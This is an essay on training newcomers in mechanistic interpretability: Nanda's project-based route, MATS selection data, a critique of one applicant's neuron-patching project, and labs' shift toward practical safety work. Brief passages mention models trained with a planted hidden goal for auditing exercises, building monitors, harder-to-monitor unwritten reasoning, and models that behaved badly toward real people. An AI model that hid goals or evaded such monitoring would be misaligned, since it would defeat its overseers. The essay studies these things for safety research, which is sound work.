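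In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. It later sacrificed its queen, which would have lost without that weakness. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before training and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

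The players learned from moves and never had to inspect activations or weights. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a magazine article, notes that it is hard to judge how complete their understanding was. It adds that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be dissatisfied with a method they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues.

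## How newcomers are trained: small projects, replication and mentoring

People learn to reverse engineer neural networks mostly from cases. The best-documented route is the one Neel Nanda recommends. In a September 2025 guide, he advises newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics and then start doing research, even if the research is poor at first.

### A month of basics

In the first stage, newcomers learn some linear algebra, program a small transformer from scratch, and practise a few techniques until they can write the code themselves. Nanda's list of essential techniques includes activation patching, dataset examples, linear probes, and using (but not training) sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a layer's activations and predicts a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true.

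One of his exercises is a whole experiment in miniature. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs GPT-2 Small on all of them, and calculates

v = (average activation on happy prompts) − (average activation on sad prompts)

The learner then adds v to the residual stream while GPT-2 generates text, and uses another model to rate how happy the text sounds. The ratings should go up. A careful learner would also try a random vector of the same length, to check that the effect depends on the direction of v.

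Nanda recommends ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) for most of the coding practice. Its interpretability tutorials, by Callum McDougall, provide programs with missing functions for learners to write and tests to check the result. Nanda tells learners to skip much of the material and start with building a transformer, inspecting activations and patching them. The tests catch programming errors, but they can't show whether a learner would know what to patch in a model that no tutorial covers.

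In an earlier guide, Nanda advised newcomers to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting on models, and to load a paper's model while reading the paper so they could test its claims. His 2025 advice goes further by setting a deadline, after which people do most of their learning through projects. He made the change partly to prevent the common mistake of reading papers for months before running anything.

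### Fast feedback first

Nanda sorts research skills by how long it takes to find out whether one has used them well:

| Time to feedback | Examples |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging an experiment; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the main concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding when to abandon a project |
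| Months | Thinking of good research questions |

In the second stage, newcomers practise the fast skills through mini-projects of one to five days each, over two to four weeks. In a typical project, they repeat a published experiment on a newer model and then extend it. In another, they form a hypothesis from an attribution graph of Gemma and test it by changing the prompt. Replication suits beginners because someone else has already chosen a workable question, and they can compare their answer with the published one.

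Nanda tells beginners to avoid projects that need a lot of computation, because they may wait days to check a single prediction if they first have to train a cross-layer transcoder. With experiments that take ten minutes, they can make and check dozens of predictions in a day. If they have learned nothing in two hours, they should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can drop the problem. At the end of each project, they spend at least an hour reviewing what went wrong.

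Fast feedback shows whether the code ran and whether a number changed, but not whether the explanation is right. Nanda counts interpreting one experiment as a fast skill, but he counts noticing that a convincing result doesn't support the claim as a slow one.

In the third stage, people work in sprints of one or two weeks, moving on to something else after each one unless the project is going very well. They now practise choosing questions, for example by listing at least 20 ideas and asking a mentor to rate them. They also start writing for other people. Nanda expects many of these projects to fail, and the short sprints limit the time lost to each failure.

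### From a question to a result

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and "distilling" the findings into a few claims. He thinks many junior researchers get stuck because they believe they should already be testing a hypothesis when they are still exploring. At that stage, it is normal to have no clear next step, and the aim is to learn as much as possible per hour.

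A good first question is narrow enough for an experiment to answer. "Which neurons make Gemma give 'Austin' a higher probability than 'Sacramento' after this sentence?" is much better than "How does Gemma store geography?" because a researcher can change a neuron and measure the effect on those probabilities.

The next step is to think of several explanations and find an experiment whose result would depend on which one is right. In another post, *My Research Process*, Nanda suggests asking how likely each piece of evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. He adds that researchers should usually assign most of the probability to an explanation they haven't thought of yet.

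Take the neuron that might have detected either commas or Colorado, and suppose it stays silent on a shopping list full of commas. With invented starting probabilities, the calculation is:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of silence on the list | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 30% | 10% | 6% |
| Colorado | 20% | 95% | 40% |
| Something else | 50% | 50% | 53% |

Each final figure is the product of the first two columns, divided by the sum of the three products (47%). Colorado is now much more likely than commas, but "something else" is still the most likely answer.

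Researchers find it harder to doubt results they like, and Nanda argues that exciting results deserve extra suspicion because most true results are dull and a fair number of false ones are exciting. His example is a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors thought it worked because of a meaningful direction in the model's activations, but later work found that a random vector worked just as well if it was large enough to disrupt the model. A simple baseline would have exposed the mistake. Nanda also asks researchers to publish randomly chosen examples alongside their best ones and to keep track of which claims they made before seeing the data.

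Nanda says that people often don't understand their project until they have to explain it in writing, and that a draft shows which experiments are missing. He usually tells the researchers he supervises to start writing a month before a conference deadline.

### Twenty hours on Dallas and San Francisco

Nanda supervises a group at MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* (2025), he asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to write up what they learned. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes one such application, which took about 20 hours over eight days. The applicant had already spent around 200 hours on attribution graphs.

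The applicant wanted to know whether comparing activations across similar prompts was enough to interpret a model's own MLP neurons, without training an autoencoder or transcoder. The applicant used Gemma-2-2B, which has 9,216 MLP neurons in each of its 26 layers. The main prompt was the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and five other prompts covered parts of it, such as Texas and Austin.

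At first look, hundreds of thousands of activations were non-zero, and most neurons seemed to fire at random places in the sentence. A minority tracked the same word or function across prompts, so the applicant needed a way to find those. The applicant had planned to group neurons automatically by their activation patterns, but couldn't test the groups without a working intervention. The applicant therefore postponed the grouping and worked on changing the model's answer first.

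Nine attempts at this failed. The approach that worked compared the Dallas sentence with the same sentence about San Francisco, which should lead to "Sacramento". Each neuron received the score

score = [a(San Francisco) − a(Dallas)] × ∂(S − A)/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation and S and A are the model's scores for "Sacramento" and "Austin". The gradient is calculated on the Dallas sentence. If a neuron's activation is 5 for San Francisco and 1 for Dallas, and the gradient is 0.5, copying the first value into the Dallas run should favour Sacramento by about 4 × 0.5 = 2. This is nearly the same formula as the one Arora and colleagues used, but with an ordinary gradient.

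The applicant copied the differences for the highest-scoring neurons in layer 19 at several positions. This raised the probability of "Sacramento" from 0.07% to 15.4%, but "Austin" was still about one and a half times as likely, so the answer didn't change. S − A improved by 5.71, compared with the 7.70 predicted from the scores.

The summary at the top of the post attributes this effect to a single neuron, number 270 in layer 19, but the applicant had patched other neurons along with it. Neuron 270 supplied an estimated 70–80% of the predicted effect. Patching it alone would have shown within minutes whether it was enough to produce the effect. A sceptical second reader can find this kind of gap before publication.

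A larger experiment changed neurons in several layers, but only at the last word. In layers 18 to 25, changing as few as five neurons could make "Sacramento" the answer, and 9 of 12 runs succeeded. The controls were good. Changing randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, and reversing the sign of the changes reversed the effect in all 12 runs. Changes to early layers did very little, which the applicant took as evidence that the relevant information is in the late layers. But the early layers may not yet have moved information about the city to the last word, so an experiment confined to that word would favour late layers anyway.

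The applicant also tested whether neuron 3428 in layer 18 helped the model name the answer, as suggested by its strongly negative activation on the word "is" just before the capital. Setting the neuron to zero slightly weakened "Austin" against "Dallas" but strengthened it against "Sacramento", so the applicant concluded that this was not a "say Austin" neuron. Small increases in its activation did favour "Austin" over "the", by about 0.1 to 0.15, which changes the odds by only 10–16%. The summary still describes the neuron as favouring content over generic words, which is a strong claim for such a small effect.

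Returning to the original question, the applicant found that the 100 neurons with the highest scores had sharper activation peaks than average, at 7.95 standard deviations against 4.13. The applicant suggests that influential neurons are also easier to interpret. However, the score is higher for neurons whose activations differ greatly between prompts, and these tend to have sharp peaks, so part of the result comes from how the neurons were picked. A sharp peak also doesn't guarantee a clear meaning, and nobody labelled the neurons blind. In a separate safety test, the method changed how the base model responded to some requests but could not overcome the refusals of a version trained to follow instructions.

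The applicant listed most of the broader limits, including the single model, the few families of prompts and the focus on the last word. The project covers a lot of the research process for 20 hours of work, including failed attempts, a change of plan, a rejected hypothesis and useful controls. The summary is the weakest part because its claims are stronger than the experiments support.

### Hackathons and mentored programmes

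Hackathons fit the same approach into a weekend. Nanda wrote the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for one run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, and set the goal of "maybe doing something useful". Participants can find out in a weekend whether they enjoy the work, but learning when to abandon a project takes longer.

Nanda's MATS stream takes longer. In the round he announced in August 2025, about 32 applicants would join a paid five-week online programme, with three weeks of preparation and mini-projects followed by a two-week full-time research sprint in pairs. About eight people, chosen mainly on that sprint, would then do 12 weeks of paid research in Berkeley, where they would write a paper in pairs and meet Nanda for 90 minutes each week.

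According to Nanda, mentors are valuable because some research skills are slow to learn. It takes years to learn which problems are promising, but someone who has learned it can give useful advice in minutes. A mentor can suggest a better control, point out an alternative explanation or tell a pair of newcomers to give up on a dead end.

He says he mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. Seven former participants do interpretability research at leading AI companies. In one cohort, five of his eight fellows started with little experience in the field. People who don't reach the final phase also seem to benefit, since he helped eight to ten of them in that cohort write papers based on their sprints.

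MATS as a whole covers much more than interpretability. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that summer's programme had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and some fellows could stay for another six months or more. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Research managers also track fellows' progress and help them when they get stuck.

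### How good is the evidence?

The evidence that case-study training produces skill is weak. Nobody has compared people who took this route with similar people who didn't. The successes above are real, but the programmes select people who already look likely to succeed, and Nanda's stream selects them twice. A published paper also reflects the mentor's ideas and the partner's work, so it is a poor measure of what one person learned.

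MATS made offers to about 120 of about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, according to its analysis of its own admissions (MATS, 2026). The analysis also found that selectors can't predict very well who will do good work. Information from the application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort.

The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes plans to screen more applicants for software engineering skill. The 2026 analysis covers three cohorts' scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test. High scorers were much more likely to be admitted, but among those admitted, scores were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings. Coding ability may still matter, because the comparison leaves out everyone who was rejected, and perhaps nearly all the fellows could program well enough.

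MATS also tried a test of research taste, the ability to recognise promising questions and good experiments. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that a randomly chosen applicant whom at least one mentor wanted outscored a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor wanted 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Scores therefore agreed modestly with mentors' preferences, but it was not yet known whether high scorers do better research, because mentors hadn't rated the cohort's work.

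Nanda's judgement can differ sharply from the central score. Fourteen of his trainees failed the central screen, but eight of them still ended up on some mentor's list, according to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*. Most of the eight probably got there through Nanda's own process. He may have seen ability that the score missed, or simply preferred people he had worked with.

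Other sources of evidence have similar problems. Mentors' ratings of separate skills rise and fall together, so they can't show whether a fellow became better at designing experiments in particular. More successful alumni are more likely to answer the alumni survey. People who apply to MATS a second time do better than first-time applicants, which could mean that practice helped, but MATS notes that more determined or capable people may be the ones who reapply.

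Nanda says the median participant rates his five-week phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. These ratings suggest that people find the phase worthwhile, but they don't measure skill. In the study by Colin and colleagues, people felt most confident about features they located badly.

A fair test of whether the MATS program teaches these skills wouldn't be very hard to run. MATS put about 63 people on a waiting list in 2026. It could offer some places to borderline applicants by lottery, then later give everyone in the lottery the same unfamiliar networks with hidden rules. If the program works, the winners should recover the rules and predict the effects of interventions more accurately than the losers.

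Until someone does this, the best argument for case-study training is that it lets people practice what researchers do, with frequent chances to be wrong. I think that is a good reason to prefer it to months of reading, but it doesn't show how much of trainees' later success comes from the training.

### What laboratories now want

Some of the skills in demand have changed since researchers found the first circuits. Nanda used to hope for complete reverse engineering of models and now considers it "basically doomed". He thinks models have some high-level structure that people can understand, plus very many minor rules of thumb that nobody will ever finish describing.

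In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and six co-authors announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team would instead work on problems that directly affect the safety of advanced AI and that it was well placed to solve, and would measure its progress by experiment.

Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that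 models have behaved badly in ways that affected real people and systems, and investigators need to find out why.

Building a monitor requires skills that tracing a curve detector doesn't teach, such as comparing the monitor with simpler methods and measuring its false alarms. Nanda recommends practising on models with a planted secret or hidden goal. In one such exercise, teams competed to identify a model's hidden goal. Teams that could use interpretability methods came first and third. A team that studied only the model's outputs came second, so someone who tried only internal methods would have missed how well the simpler approach worked.

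He also warns newcomers that they may pick up questions from older papers that the field has moved past. Finding the components involved in a task was once enough for a result, but he now wants the circuit to reveal something less obvious about the model. He no longer recommends research on toy models, though he still encourages work on attribution graphs.

AI assistants are changing the training too. In 2025, Nanda noticed that his fellows had become much better within six months, and he attributed part of the improvement to language models. He advised people to use the models constantly, but to do the tutorial exercises themselves and to rewrite important experiments by hand if an assistant had written most of the code.

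The assistants have since become much more independent. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes having Claude search the literature, propose methods and train models by itself. Claude worked on ten types of failure, such as violating people's privacy, and for all ten it found changes that improved the benchmark results without reducing the models' abilities. People had already built the benchmarks, so Claude had a clear number to improve, which a newcomer's project rarely has.

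AI assistants create a problem for Nanda's route because they can increasingly take over writing and running experiments, the skills with the fastest feedback. Newcomers develop the skills with slower feedback partly by running many experiments and seeing their guesses fail. An assistant lets them test more guesses in a day, provided they write down what they expect before it reports the result. If they only read its conclusions, they may finish far more projects but learn less from each.

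### Is full reverse engineering still worth learning?

The main argument against training newcomers to reverse engineer circuits is the time it takes. A newcomer could spend months tracing a circuit that no employer needs explained, while two of the largest interpretability teams want people who can investigate current models. Circuits also become harder to explain completely as models grow. Even the question about Dallas involved hundreds of neurons. A probe that reliably detects dangerous requests can be useful long before anyone can explain every neuron involved.

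One argument in favour is that the original purpose still applies. testingthewaters points out that researchers hoped to anticipate problems in future models as well as explain those already found. A monitor built from known examples may miss a new kind of failure, which an understanding of the mechanism might reveal earlier. This is still mostly a hope, since most of the circuits people have traced so far carry out harmless tasks.

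The technical outlook is also less settled than the changed priorities suggest. If Cammarata's reversal on single neurons proves correct, reverse engineering could take much less work, especially if agents do the labelling. The talks between OpenAI and Goodfire that The Information reported show that at least one large company takes this possibility seriously. A newcomer who learned only to train probes would struggle to judge either side of the dispute.

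Tracing at least one circuit in full has a practical benefit: it teaches people what a complete explanation requires, and how easily a good label or a successful intervention can fall short of one. Someone who has had to explain a circuit's mistakes will probably ask better questions about a probe. A small network is enough, preferably one with a known answer, and the exercise could fit into one of Nanda's two-week sprints. After that, I would advise most newcomers to work on current models and return to full reverse engineering when a practical method fails and they need to know why.
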